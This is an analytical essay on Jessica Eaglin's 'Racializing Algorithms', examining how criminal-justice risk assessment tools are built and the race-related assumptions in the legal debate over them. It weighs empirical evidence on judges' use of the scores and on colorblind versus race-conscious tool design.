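# Jessica Eaglin's "Racializing Algorithms": race and risk assessment in criminal law

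## The article, the risk tools and its theory of race

*Racializing Algorithms* is a June 2023 article in the *California Law Review* by Jessica M. Eaglin, who then taught at Indiana University's Maurer School of Law and now teaches at Cornell. It is about algorithmic risk assessment, the use of statistical rules to score how likely a person is to reoffend, face another arrest or miss a court date. Judges in much of the United States consult these risk tools when they decide on bail or sentences.

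Legal scholars have argued for years about whether the tools harm Black defendants, and they mostly recommend either adjusting the tools or abolishing them. Eaglin argues that this debate itself helps spread ideas about race that make inequality look normal, because its participants treat race as something that already exists for a tool to count or ignore. A better tool would leave those ideas in place, and a ban might too, so she asks legal scholars to expose and contest the ideas themselves.

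### How developers build a risk tool

Eaglin (2017), in *Constructing Recidivism Risk*, went through the construction of these tools stage by stage, and her later article relies on that account.

Developers start with records of people who have already been charged or convicted. For one of Ohio's tools, researchers used data on 681 adults who had faced charges and gone on to probation services between September 2006 and February 2007. The company Northpointe, since renamed equivant, used 30,000 presentence reports and probation intake cases for the general score in COMPAS, a leading commercial tool. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission used reports on 41,563 people, but its data covered only four of the state's 67 counties. Such records contain mistakes, and researchers have to decide how to handle them. If a file says that a 27-year-old has just finished a 100-year sentence for armed robbery,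 one researcher might read the figure as ten years, another might read it as one, and a third might drop the person from the data.

Developers then choose an outcome to predict. "Recidivism" could mean a conviction, a charge, an arrest or a missed meeting with a probation officer. Most developers settle on arrest. The Ohio tools predict an arrest for a new crime within one year, and COMPAS predicts any arrest, felony or misdemeanor, within about two. The designers of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, a Canadian tool, instead used new charges for violent offenses, along with violent acts inside institutions that their research assistants thought would have led to charges outside. Edward Latessa, who led the Ohio team, said it used arrest because waiting for later stages of the criminal process would have meant a longer study. But an arrest counts against a person in the data even if prosecutors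 declined to bring a charge. A tool that predicts arrests therefore predicts what the police will do as well as what the defendant will do.

Developers next choose which predictive factors to test, and criminologists have published many candidates. A 1996 meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, found seventeen factors with a strong statistical link to recidivism, including criminal companions, age, gender, family structure, socioeconomic status and race. Developers don't have to follow this research. Pennsylvania's developers looked at which factors other tools used and kept the ones their own data contained. According to Eaglin, no risk tool used in American criminal law in 2023 took race as an input, though scholars disagree about whether one should.

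A statistical model shows which factors tend to accompany the chosen outcome, and the developers give each factor a weight. The Canadian guide has twelve factors, including marital status, trouble in elementary school and whether the person lived with their biological parents until sixteen. The weighted total ranks defendants by how closely they resemble the people in the old records who reoffended, as the developers defined reoffending. The developers then divide the ranking into bands labeled low, medium or high risk. Choosing the cutoffs is a policy decision about how much risk the public should tolerate, even when a private company makes it.

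The usual tool at sentencing is a checklist of fixed factors, and Eaglin notes that most tools in criminal law would not qualify as artificial intelligence or machine learning. Officials were using earlier versions by the 1930s, but the tools are now more firmly established in law. New Jersey requires judges to consider a risk assessment before any decision on release before trial. Ohio requires its corrections department to select a single validated tool for courts, probation departments, prisons and parole boards, while Illinois and Louisiana permit judges to use one. At the bail stage, the risk label can influence whether a defendant goes home, with or without supervision, or waits in jail. At sentencing, it can affect the choice between probation and prison, the length of the term and the conditions of supervision.

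In her earlier article, Eaglin concluded that such design choices inevitably place people from disadvantaged backgrounds, especially Black men, in the higher risk bands. She proposed giving the public more say over the design. Her 2023 article focuses on the people who argue about the tools rather than on the tools themselves.

### Two accounts of mass incarceration

About 2.2 million people were in American prisons and jails when Eaglin wrote, which she rounds to 1 percent of adults. At the end of 2019, Black adults were imprisoned at more than five times the rate of white adults. Reformers have promoted risk tools as part of the solution, but their expectations of the tools depend on what they think has gone wrong. Eaglin explains these differences using a distinction borrowed from another law professor.

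In *The Consensus Myth in Criminal Justice Reform* (2018), Benjamin Levin argued that the apparent agreement on criminal justice reform in the United States conceals two different complaints. People who hold the "over" view believe that criminal law has a legitimate purpose and that there is a right amount of punishment, which the country has exceeded. People who hold the "mass" view object to criminal law's effects on society, because it marginalizes whole groups and worsens inequalities of power. To distinguish the two views, Levin supposes that every person in prison is guilty as charged, in which case the "mass" complaint would still stand.

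Eaglin renames these the incarceration perspective and the carceral state perspective. Scholars who take the incarceration perspective see mass incarceration as the product of bad policy choices, which better policy can correct, and they see a good risk tool as better policy. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that drafts model laws, argued in its 2017 sentencing proposals, for example, that if judges use the tools to keep low-risk offenders out of prison, the state saves prison space for serious cases and spares families the harm of needless confinement. These scholars also worry about race. When the news organization ProPublica reported in 2016 that a commercial tool was biased against Black defendants, they treated the reported bias as a defect to investigate and, if possible, repair, so they tend to favor adjusting the tools.

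Adherents of the carceral state perspective start from the view that criminal law has become a way of governing poor and Black people, and that prison is only one part of it. They distrust risk tools because a tool that moves people from prison to electronic monitoring may leave that system of governing in place and extend it to more people. The criminologists Malcolm Feeley and Jonathan Simon had already warned in 1992 of a turn toward low-cost management of a permanent class of offenders. Several legal scholars in this camp want courts to stop using the tools.

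Eaglin says that not everyone fits this division. Aziz Huq accepts the carceral state theme that criminal law helps to reproduce racial inequality, and then proposes a way to design algorithms that takes account of it. Levin found the same mixing across the wider literature, with some writers using the two views interchangeably. He worried that "over" proposals, which politicians find easier to accept, can lend legitimacy to the deeper faults that concern "mass" critics. Eaglin extends this worry to the "mass" critics' own proposals.

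### What both sides take for granted

In her view, scholars in both camps treat race as "a thing that already exists in the social world". Some ask whether a risk tool widens the gap between Black and white defendants, and others ask whether the whole criminal justice system does so with the tool's help. Both camps start with racial groups that are already in place and ranked, then study what happens to them. They leave out how the groups came to have their present meaning and what sustains it now.

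A fair reply to Eaglin's complaint is that a researcher can count arrests by race without believing that race is natural, much as an economist can compare incomes by nationality while knowing that people invented nations. The complaint also fits the carceral state literature less well than the other camp. Dorothy Roberts, whose work Eaglin places in that literature, wrote in 2019 that prediction is "essential to the very concept of race", which is hard to reconcile with taking race for granted. Eaglin allows for such cases by saying only that the scholarship "tends" to make the assumption, and she credits Roberts and Sean Hill, among others, with connecting risk tools to white supremacy. But she finds that they neglect beliefs other than the one they mainly attack, that Black people are prone to crime. She wants to know which ideas about race make a risk tool attractive to people who sincerely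 oppose racial inequality.

Eaglin's answer to the researcher who only counts depends on a theory of what race is. If race consists partly of how people talk and reason, careless talk about it helps it persist. That would not be so if race were like height, which doesn't change with how people talk about it.

### Race as something people make through law

Eaglin's theory of race comes from critical race theory, a body of legal scholarship on how law creates and sustains racial hierarchy, including through rules that look neutral. She takes her definition of race from Ian Haney López, who in 1994 described a race as a large group of people loosely joined by "historically contingent, socially significant elements of their morphology and/or ancestry". Hair, skin and descent are real, but people invented the meanings attached to them, and those meanings vary by place and period. Eaglin calls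 race a social construct in this sense, which applies to white people as much as to anyone else.

Critical race theorists hold that people make race, and they accept that some officials are prejudiced. But they explain racial hierarchy, the unequal ranking of racial groups in power, resources and status, by structure rather than prejudice. By structure they mean rules and routines across many institutions that distribute benefits and burdens along racial lines, whatever the people who apply them feel. Much of this is mundane, and Khiara Bridges, a legal scholar on whom Eaglin draws repeatedly, speaks of an "element of banality" in structural racism. The rules survive because they look like common sense, so few people think to challenge them.

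In this literature, whiteness refers to a social position of advantage that passes for the normal standard, rather than to a skin color. Cheryl Harris gave the idea its best-known legal form in her 1993 article *Whiteness as Property*. She compared whiteness to property because American law had protected it so consistently, and wrote that the law constructs it as "not merely race, but race plus privilege". The advantage is hard to see because courts and scholars use it as the baseline for measuring everyone else's disadvantage and seldom ask how that baseline arose. Eaglin adds that the standard disciplines white people too, by pressing them to live up to it.

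Eaglin's own argument relies most on co-production, the claim that law, meaning what legislators, judges, officials and lawyers do and write, makes race in two ways at once. It creates unequal conditions and spreads ideas that make those conditions seem natural. For the general point, Eaglin cites Devon Carbado, who wrote that "the law does not simply reflect ideas about race" but constructs race. For law's role in legitimating racial meanings, she cites Kimberlé Crenshaw's 1988 article on civil rights reform. Eaglin thinks scholars of criminal justice have studied the unequal conditions closely but neglected the ideas. She means to fill that gap, which is why she writes so little about how well the algorithms work.

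### The example of forced sterilization

The only historical case this part of the article discusses is forced sterilization, which American states carried out in the 1930s and were still carrying out in the 1960s and later. Eaglin writes that the practice may have been the same, but the racial ideas behind it had changed. Officials first justified it as a way to purify the white race, and later by claiming that Black people were socially deficient.

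Eaglin gives this history only a few sentences. Melissa Murray's *Abortion, Sterilization, and the Universe of Reproductive Rights* (2022) begins with *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 case in which the Supreme Court let Virginia sterilize Carrie Buck, a poor white eighteen-year-old whom the state had labeled "feeble minded". The state probably took an interest in Buck because she was white. Eugenicists, who wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children, mainly wanted to keep what they saw as bad heredity out of the white race. They regarded other races as already inferior, and segregation kept most Black people out of the institutions where doctors performed the sterilizations.

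By the 1960s eugenics had lost its scientific standing, but many of the statutes remained. In 1964 a North Carolina welfare caseworker took an interest in Nial Cox, a pregnant, unmarried Black teenager. After the birth, the caseworker told the family that they would lose their benefits unless Cox had an operation to prevent further pregnancies. The doctor recorded her as "mentally deficient", which allowed her to be sterilized under state law, although nobody had evaluated her. Cox believed the operation was reversible and learned otherwise only years later, when she was engaged and hoping for more children. In the 1960s Black people made up about 25 percent of North Carolina's population and 60 percent of the people sterilized under the state program.

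The justification did change, as Eaglin says. But the targets also changed, from mostly poor white people to disproportionately Black women, and it is a stretch to call the practice the same. Bridges (2019), Eaglin's source for the example, treats the shift in targets as central in *White Privilege and White Disadvantage*. In Bridges's account, the state showed its contempt for Black people before the civil rights movement by ignoring their reproduction, and afterwards, once they could claim welfare, by policing it. Cost to the taxpayer had become the main argument four decades after *Buck* (1927), but it was not wholly new. Murray points out that Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes was already complaining in that case about people who "sap the strength of the State".

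The example still supports the broader claim, which Eaglin shares with Bridges, that methods of racial domination change with circumstances, so a critic who expects the old methods will overlook new ones. It gives weaker support to the view that ideas can be studied apart from practice, because in this case the two changed together.

### Racism as a way of thinking

This leads Eaglin to define racism in an unusual way, as "a mode of thought shaped by racial assumptions" together with the human practices it influences. A racial assumption is a belief about what race or racism is, often unstated, that is expressed in law or legal debate. The definition requires neither hatred nor intent. A scholar can work hard to reduce the number of Black people in prison and still take part in racism, in this sense, by reasoning from racial assumptions. Readers who use the word to mean ill will are likely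 to think the scholar is being accused of it, which the definition does not imply.

Eaglin takes her image for the problem from the novelist Toni Morrison. In *Playing in the Dark*, a 1992 book on race in American literature, Morrison describes looking into a fishbowl at the fish, the pebbles and the little castles, and then suddenly noticing the bowl itself, "the structure that transparently (and invisibly) permits the ordered life it contains". Eaglin opens her article with the passage and returns to it at the end. In her use of the image, the fish are the Black and Brown people whom criminal law harms, and the bowl is the set of ideas that produces race and maintains the racial hierarchy. Scholars of risk tools have studied the fish closely. Morrison's onlooker only fails to see the bowl, but Eaglin thinks these scholars are also helping to make it.

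Claims like this are interpretive. The article reports no new data. Instead, Eaglin reads statutes, court decisions, policy documents and other scholars' work for the beliefs they express. Readers can check whether a text expresses a particular belief, but it is much harder to check her further claim that expressing the belief in legal debate helps to keep racial hierarchy in place. She bases that claim on the theory.

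She finds three such beliefs in the law and scholarship on risk tools. The first is that racial prejudice runs so deep in judges and other officials that only something nonhuman, such as an algorithm, can correct for it. The second is that the tools have almost no downside for society, which she traces to the conviction that a technical answer to racial inequality must be morally right. The third is that race is fixed, a belief she finds both in scholars who would exclude race from a tool's design and in those who would include it.

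## The belief that a machine can correct human prejudice

Many lawyers who support risk tools reason that judges are biased, often without knowing it, and that the bias runs too deep for training or good intentions to remove. They conclude that judges need help from something that isn't human. The American Law Institute openly raised the problem of bias in its 2017 sentencing proposals, warning that "conscious or unconscious" biases may affect officials' guesses about an offender's future.

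In *Racializing Algorithms*, Eaglin objects that if only a nonhuman device can deal with racism, race itself starts to look nonhuman, a fixed part of the world rather than something people made and could change. She adds that once reformers agree that the device is the answer to racism, they have less reason to consider bigger changes, such as spending on institutions of care. Her main example of this reasoning is an article by the law professor Sandra Mayson, whose argument is harder to answer than Eaglin's summary suggests.

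### The case for the tools

Sandra Mayson argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that the problem is prediction itself. "All prediction functions like a mirror," she writes. If police arrested Black people more often in the past, any accurate forecast of arrests will rate Black people as riskier. A judge who relies on experience also predicts from the past, usually using the same facts, such as a criminal record. Giving up the algorithm therefore means relying on a less precise reflection of the same past.

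She then argues that unaided judges are probably worse. Judges put too much weight on the current charge and on cases they happen to remember, and some are racially hostile or unconsciously biased. Judges may also not know why they think a defendant is dangerous, whereas outsiders can examine most tools, measure their racial effects and demand changes. Eaglin sets this last argument aside in a footnote as outside her scope. That is a large omission, because even a judge with no prejudice would be hard to audit, so the argument doesn't depend on how deep prejudice runs.

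Mayson concedes that the case for the tools' greater accuracy is not conclusive and that a score can seem more scientific than it is. She also warns that adding a tool to a judge's own risk assessment is likely to compound the racial effects of both. American courts generally combine the two in this way, since the judge still makes the final decision.

According to Eaglin, Mayson "narrowly construed racial inequality as a product of unequal treatment" by individual officials. That description fits a few pages of Mayson's article but leaves out much of the rest. Mayson calls the risk of arrest a function of disadvantage. She argues that the ease of counting arrests doesn't justify predicting "any arrest", and that if no data fairly represent serious crime, officials have no basis for predicting it. Where the data are good enough, she wants the state to respond to high risk with support by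 default and to reserve restraint for the few people who pose an acute threat. Eaglin mentions this proposal only in a footnote.

Christopher Slobogin is a more straightforward advocate of risk tools. *Technology is Not the Boogeyman* summarizes the case he made in his 2021 book *Just Algorithms*. He estimates that the offenders at highest risk of violent reoffending make up less than 20 percent of American prisoners, and argues that if risk tools can identify them, states could release most of the others early without much danger to the public. He thinks the tools predict better than people do, vary less from case to case, and have biases that are easier to find and fix. They also put a number on how many harmless people to lock up in order to hold one dangerous person, a choice judges now make vaguely.

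Slobogin accepts that people may find it repugnant to lengthen a sentence because of someone's age or childhood. He proposes that legislatures set accuracy standards, make companies disclose their data or give the work to universities, and guarantee a full hearing with a lawyer before a score can lengthen anyone's sentence.

In *Just Algorithms*, a review of Slobogin's book, Aziz Huq (2021) admires the technical chapters but finds the book too quick about race. Slobogin had written that if structural racism produces unequal crime rates, the fault lies with the whole criminal justice system and risk assessment is not the central problem. Huq replies that the critics are objecting to an earlier decision to handle social problems through criminal law instead of social support. This is close to Eaglin's worry that the tools crowd out larger reforms, which one can share without accepting her theory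 of race.

### What the studies of bias show

Eaglin first responds to Mayson by arguing that the research on bias can be read in other ways. Mayson cites a 2014 study of federal charging and sentencing, in which M. Marit Rehavi and Sonja Starr found that Black defendants were 1.75 times as likely as similar white defendants to face a charge that carried a mandatory minimum sentence. Eaglin says that Rehavi and Starr themselves doubted that this proved massive unconscious bias.

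The passage she quotes supports her less than that. Rehavi and Starr say they can't rule out differences between the defendants that weren't recorded in the data. If discrimination is the cause, they write, it "might well be implicit biases", such as officials feeling less empathy for Black defendants. They more pointedly doubt another explanation, that officials treat race as a clue to who will reoffend, because they would expect such beliefs to matter more at some sentence levels than at others, and the gap they found was surprisingly stable.

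Still, Eaglin needs only the weaker point that you can't tell from the ratio alone what caused it, and she is right about that. The finding also concerns charges, which prosecutors choose, and a score given to a judge at sentencing comes too late to change them.

Later work gives her some support. Light and Vachuska (2024), in *Does Racial Bias Explain the Black-White Sentencing Gap across U.S. Courts?*, compared measures of racial bias in the areas around federal courts with those courts' sentencing gaps, and found no evidence that areas with more implicit or explicit bias had wider gaps. But they measured bias in the surrounding areas rather than in the judges, so the result doesn't show that any particular judge is unbiased. Experiments with judges and jurors, and studies of randomly assigned cases, do point to bias against out-groups. It seems safe to say that some judges are biased,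 and that nobody knows how much of the racial gap this explains.

Eaglin's second answer concerns how researchers look for bias. They usually compare a Black and a white defendant who match on everything else, including the charge and the criminal record. Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued in 2019 that this method relies on a misunderstanding of race. If race is a social construct, it partly consists of things like where people live and how police treat them, which help produce their criminal records. If researchers control for all of that, it is unclear what "race" is left to have an effect. A researcher who controls for prior arrests may be subtracting some of the racism she wants to measure.

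This objection is a good reason not to treat the leftover gap as the whole of racial inequality, but it doesn't make the gap meaningless. If judges read the same case file and choose a longer sentence when the defendant appears to be Black, something is wrong with how they decide, whichever theory of race is correct. The objection also applies to critics of the tools, who often rely on matched comparisons themselves.

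In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) applied causal methods to the records that ProPublica had gathered about COMPAS, and concluded that models of its type add racial bias to what is already in the data. If they are right, Mayson's mirror distorts what it reflects, though she had herself written that prediction "replicates and magnifies" inequality. But they also say that race "actually causes" higher risk scores. This claim treats race as a separable cause, and Kohler-Hausmann disputes that it is one.

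### What judges did with the scores

If the tools correct for prejudice, racial gaps should narrow when judges start to use them. The most detailed test comes from Virginia, which in the early 2000s began to score people convicted of nonviolent felonies so that judges could keep the low-risk ones out of jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) compared eligible and ineligible cases before and after the change. Judges responded to the scores, but the researchers detected no drop in incarceration or gain in public safety.

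In their *Online Appendix* (2023), the Black-white gap in incarceration narrowed by 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points, depending on the years included, but none of these estimates was distinguishable from zero. The gap in sentence length grew by about 6 percent over a six-year window, with a margin of error running from a slight narrowing to a widening of about 15 percent. The tool clearly didn't close the gap and may have widened it somewhat.

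Black defendants also received sentences about 12 percent longer than other defendants with the same judge, the same risk score and the same recommended sentence under the state's guidelines. In a 2019 working version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac found that racial gaps grew in the courts where the tool seemed to influence judges most. According to the Equal Justice Initiative, a legal advocacy group, Black defendants in those courts became 4 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than comparable white defendants, and their sentences grew 17 percent longer. The gaps grew partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges more readily excused high scores in white defendants.

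The economist Alex Albright found something similar in bail decisions. When the tool's recommendation was lenient, the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores grew, because some judges followed the recommendations more than others.

A randomized trial gives a cleaner comparison. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, studied the Public Safety Assessment, a nine-factor checklist for bail decisions, which judges received in randomly chosen cases. *Man and Machine*, a review of the field by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), describes it as the first field trial of its kind, with 1,891 cases. Judges followed the recommendation 70 percent of the time when they saw it, but the rates of error about reoffending did not differ significantly from those in cases decided without it. The result held across racial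 groups. A trial of this size could miss a small effect, particularly within one group, but a large one is unlikely.

Supporters of the tools can blame the judges for all this. Slobogin would stop judges from overriding the score, and the Virginia figures support his case, since judges there applied the same scores unequally. But tying judges to a tool helps only if the tool is better than they are, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report conflicting results on whether it is. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) simulated bail decisions by a machine-learning model and found that it could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent, or jailing by up to 41.9 percent, while reducing racial disparities. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), using the randomized trial, found that the Public Safety Assessment alone made more mistakes than the judges and recommended cash bail too readily. Victoria Angelova and colleagues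 (2025) found that, in a sample of 62 judges, a minority did better than the algorithm when they overrode it.

So Mayson's claim that unaided judges are "very likely to be worse" holds for some tools and some judges. The simulated model that did best also differs from the simple checklists most courts use.

None of this evidence tests Eaglin's claim that arguing for risk tools makes race seem more natural to lawyers or voters. A legislature can use sentencing data to check whether its tool has narrowed a racial gap, which is most of what it needs to know. To test Eaglin's claim, researchers would have to measure beliefs, for example by giving people the standard argument for risk tools and then asking what they think causes racial inequality and which reforms they support. Eaglin cites no such experiment. Still, her underlying question, why so many people expected so much of these tools,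 is more interesting given how little the tools do about racial gaps.

### Does trusting a tool make race nonhuman?

Eaglin is wrong to infer that anyone who proposes a nonhuman remedy must see the problem as nonhuman. An orchestra that holds auditions behind a screen assumes that its judges can't fully control their prejudice against women, and the screen is useful because that prejudice is human. The orchestra can use the screen without believing that sexism, or the social meaning of being a woman, is a fact of nature.

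Believing that racism is very hard to remove also does not imply that race is natural. Derrick Bell, a founder of critical race theory, subtitled his 1992 book *The Permanence of Racism*, and Eaglin cites him with approval. Mayson makes a much weaker claim than permanence, since her comparison between judges and tools depends on "the state of practice and the state of our knowledge", both of which can change.

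The tools' defenders probably don't see them as nonhuman, either. Slobogin wants legislatures to decide what the tools should predict, and Mayson cites Eaglin's earlier work on the value judgments that go into building them. Eaglin has better evidence about public discussion. The law professor Pauline Kim has observed that people in such discussions tend to imagine an algorithm as objective, with one correct answer. A looser version of Eaglin's claim could therefore be true. Years of talk about machines that fix racism might make people less inclined to think that institutions can change, even if no speaker believes that race is nonhuman. This psychological claim needs the kind of experiment described above.

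Her point that algorithms crowd out other reforms is easier to check. She notes that activists have proposed bail reforms without algorithms, including community funds that pay strangers' bail. She also cites Sean Hill's observation that officials came to pit risk tools against such alternatives. After the Supreme Court weakened mandatory sentencing guidelines in 2004 and 2005, some scholars likewise turned to risk assessment as the next way to guide judges.

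Agreement about the tools was never as complete as Eaglin implies. Mayson reports that more than a hundred civil rights organizations opposed pretrial risk tools in 2018, and that grassroots groups in Pennsylvania had effectively halted a sentencing tool that state law required. Mayson supports both the tools and social spending on the people they rate as risky. To show that the tools crowd out larger reforms, someone would have to compare later reforms in places that adopted a tool with those in similar places that didn't.

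### What the tools cost

The second assumption is that risk tools are the morally right response to racial inequality and have almost no downsides for society. Eaglin describes two kinds of downsides that people overlook as a result.

The material costs include federal spending. Congress created the Law Enforcement Assistance Administration in 1968 to help states modernize their police, courts and prisons. Its budget grew from $60 million in 1968–69 to $268 million in 1970, and at its peak exceeded $1 billion a year. Much of this went to policing, but the agency also paid for sentencing guidelines and shared databases of criminal records. The Reagan administration closed it in 1982. Its successors in the Justice Department have helped fund the Justice Reinvestment Initiative, a public-private program that has been a key promoter of risk tools.

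Public money also paid for the data. All current tools rely on police, court and other criminal justice records, which the law professor Ngozi Okidegbe calls "carceral knowledge sources." In the 1970s the federal government guided states toward collecting these records centrally, and in 1995 Congress began paying states to computerize them. By 2002 courts across the country were moving to put their records online. Eaglin concludes that if a risk tool is cheap to build, it is because the law made the data cheap.

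This is a useful correction to the view that the tools came from private ingenuity alone, but it is less informative about what a tool costs today. The billion-dollar figure is the peak budget of an entire agency, most of whose work had nothing to do with risk scores. Police and courts would also keep records without risk tools, so only part of the cost of record-keeping is attributable to the tools.

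The other harms are epistemic, in that they affect how people think. Eaglin argues that risk tools make sense only after officials have redefined some basic concepts of criminal law. Rehabilitation once meant helping a person change, but it increasingly means managing that person's risk efficiently under supervision. Dangerousness has come to mean the probability of reoffending, and racial justice has become a technical question about whether a score is accurate. In each case, she says, the new meaning hides the social conditions that put people at risk of arrest.

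Virginia's judges are a partial counterexample. Age is one of the best predictors of crime, so the tool gave young defendants high scores. The judges often showed them leniency anyway, consistent with the old view that the young are less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. The tool may have changed official vocabulary, but it didn't displace the judges' older ideas about blame. Eaglin might reply that the change is slower and wider than one sentencing program, and parole boards were indeed using risk scores in the 1930s. But if the change was already under way then, the tools may be a result of it as much as a cause.

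### Why the costs stay out of politics

Eaglin attributes the lack of controversy to racism, by which she means a way of thinking. Many Americans see racism as individual prejudice, so a tool that promises to restrain prejudiced individuals looks like money well spent, and few people ask what it costs. She argues that lawmakers invest in information technology because of race, and that race then puts the spending beyond criticism.

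Eaglin's best evidence comes from Naomi Murakawa's history of federal crime policy. Murakawa found that liberals and conservatives in the 1970s both supported modernizing criminal justice as a response to race, for different reasons. That fits the first half of the claim, but the second half has simpler explanations. Scoring a nine-item checklist costs very little compared with a year in prison, so a legislator looking for savings will look at prisons. The money for these tools is also spread across federal grants and the budgets of courts and probation offices, where few voters would notice it. Government databases also seldom become an election issue, even in fields with no obvious connection to race.

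Eaglin acknowledges in a footnote that there are "other explanations as well", but she doesn't weigh them. A comparison with similar software in a less racially charged area, such as tax collection, would help. If racial assumptions protect this spending, that software should attract more criticism. Without such evidence, low prices and scattered budgets explain most of what she describes.

Eaglin also overstates how many people think the tools have no drawbacks. The American Law Institute said they would save money compared with prison, which is a claim about the balance of costs and benefits. Mayson and Slobogin both list serious drawbacks.

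Eaglin argues that the tools do another harm, and the evidence is more favorable to her on this point. Because the tools appear to have corrected for bias, she argues, people will take Black defendants' high scores as confirmation that Black people are dangerous. In her view, release then becomes a reward for a deserving few, whom the public tends to picture as white. Nobody in this literature has measured the effect on public belief, but judges in Virginia were more lenient toward white defendants than Black defendants with the same score.

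## The debate over using race in a tool's design

The third assumption, that race is fixed, comes from a more technical argument among lawyers about whether developers may use a defendant's race when they build a risk tool. In what Eaglin calls the colorblind approach, developers keep race out of the tool, and sometimes also factors correlated with it. In the race-conscious approach, they use race in the design to make the results less unequal. Eaglin asks what both sides must believe about race to have this argument, and takes no position in *Racializing Algorithms* on which design is right.

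### The case for leaving race out

The colorblind position starts from the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, which courts read as grounds for deep suspicion of government decisions that depend on race. Dawinder Sidhu argued in 2015 that the Supreme Court's rulings leave "no room for race-conscious risk assessment tools". Eaglin also cites *Buck v. Davis* (2017), a Texas death penalty case. At Duane Buck's sentencing, his own lawyer called a psychologist who testified that Black people were statistically more likely to be violent in future. The Court ruled for Buck because his lawyer had been incompetent, but it also made clear that a state can't argue that a defendant is dangerous because of his race. A tool that added points for being Black would treat race as evidence of danger in much the same way.

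Sonja Starr argued in 2014 that developers should leave out gender and poverty too, partly because she doubted that the tools predict well enough to justify the discrimination.

Leaving race out of a tool doesn't remove its influence, because many other factors are correlated with it. Pauline Kim reports in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that researchers disagree about how to define fairness but agree that blinding a model to race won't prevent biased results. Removing every correlated factor too might leave no useful factors for prediction. Xiang (2022) points out that most techniques for reducing bias use race or a proxy for it, while American courts strongly prefer decisions that are blind to race.

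### How a race-conscious tool works

In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie (2020) proposed a way around this. They would use race when estimating from past cases how much weight to give each factor, but not when applying those weights to new defendants.

In an invented example, the records cover four groups of equal size, and the only factor besides race is the number of prior arrests.

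| Group | Actual rearrest rate | Score without race | Score with race averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, 0 prior arrests | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| White, 2 prior arrests | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| Black, 2 prior arrests | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| Black, 4 prior arrests | 40% | 40% | 35% |

Among white people, those with two more arrests have a rearrest rate 10 points higher, or 5 points per arrest, and the same is true among Black people. But a straight line fitted to all four groups without using race rises by 7.5 points per arrest. The extra 2.5 points appear because people with more arrests in these records are more likely to be Black, and Black people have a higher rearrest rate than white people with the same number of arrests. Yang and Dobbie call this a proxy effect, meaning that the weight on arrests includes some of the statistical effect of race.

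If developers include race in the estimation, they get this formula:

score = 10 + 5 × (prior arrests) + 10 × (1 if Black, 0 if White)

Using race directly would give two people of different races different scores even if their records were identical, which is the problem in *Buck v. Davis*. Yang and Dobbie would instead enter the same value for everyone, the average of the race variable. Half the people in the example are Black, so the average is 0.5 and everyone gets 5 points. The scores become 15, 25 and 35 percent, and the average gap between Black and white scores falls from 15 points to 10.

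The correction makes the scores somewhat less accurate, since those for people with no arrests and with four arrests are now each 5 points off. It doesn't change the ranking, because with only one factor, people with more arrests still score higher. A court that released the lowest-scoring half would release the same people with or without the correction, but a court with a fixed cutoff of 38 percent would release different people. Real tools have several factors, and changing their relative weights can change the ranking too.

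Yang and Dobbie's other method estimates the weights from white defendants alone and applies them to everyone. They suggest using the group with the least distorted records as the baseline.

In *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (2019), Aziz Huq proposed the more direct approach of setting different cutoffs for different racial groups, so that a court might, for example, require a higher score before detaining a Black defendant. Huq conceded that this would be in "serious constitutional jeopardy". Yang and Dobbie like the idea because it keeps the most accurate predictions, but they also doubt that it is legal. A federal statute quoted in Jason Bent's *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020) already forbids employers to use different cutoff scores on employment tests because of race.

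Kim thinks lawyers are too quick to treat every use of race as discrimination that needs special justification. A developer might use racial data to check whether the records represent Black defendants properly, or might switch to predicting a different outcome after seeing the racial effects of predicting the first. Neither step favors one individual over another. Several models will often predict about equally well, so a white defendant has no obvious right to the score from a particular one. Kim accepts that some methods are probably illegal and that the legality of others, including some that use race when making a prediction, is unclear.

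### The New York City test

Yang and Dobbie tested their methods on New York City bail records from November 2008 to November 2013. Using 264,379 cases of Black and white men whom judges had released before trial, they predicted who would fail to appear in court, the only risk New York law then allowed judges to consider. Sixteen percent of the Black defendants and 10 percent of the white defendants missed a court date. The model had eleven factors besides race, such as age, the current charge and earlier missed court dates, all correlated with race.

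Yang and Dobbie then simulated releasing the half of these defendants with the lowest scores. Black men made up 76 percent of the sample but 63.6 percent of those released when the model used race directly. Their share of those released was 69.5 percent when the model left race out, 70.4 percent when Yang and Dobbie averaged race, and 70.3 percent when they estimated the weights from white defendants alone. The share of released defendants who missed court hardly changed, at 8.38 percent with race left out and 8.40 percent with race averaged.

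In these data, most of the improvement over using race directly comes from leaving it out, and the correction adds less than one percentage point. If the city released 70 percent of defendants, averaging race would add only about 0.4 points, and the white-only method would do slightly worse than leaving race out.

Yang and Dobbie estimate that averaging race would have freed 3,500 more Black defendants over the period, with 76 more failures to appear. They seem to have multiplied the differences by all 379,048 cases that reached a bail decision. If the city released only half of those defendants, the figures would be about 1,700 and 38. That is still a lot of people to keep out of jail for very few more missed court dates. But the estimate comes from a simulation on past cases, limited to people whom judges had chosen to release, and real judges often depart from a tool's advice.

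### Who assigns the labels

All these methods need a record of each person's race, and the people who label data are usually not the people the data describe. Eaglin argues that if courts allowed race as a factor, they would be endorsing the power of officials and companies to decide who belongs to which race, and "to see, then unsee, race for society".

That power can change the scores. Suppose a clerk in the invented example had recorded the Black group with two prior arrests as White. Everyone still recorded as Black would then have four arrests. Among the people recorded as White, the rearrest rate is 10 percent with no arrests and averages 25 percent with two, so the formula adds 7.5 points per arrest. At four arrests it gives 40 percent, which is the rate for the group still recorded as Black. The race coefficient, the number of points the formula adds for being Black, is therefore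 zero. Averaging race then has no effect, and the scores return to the original 10, 25 and 40 percent.

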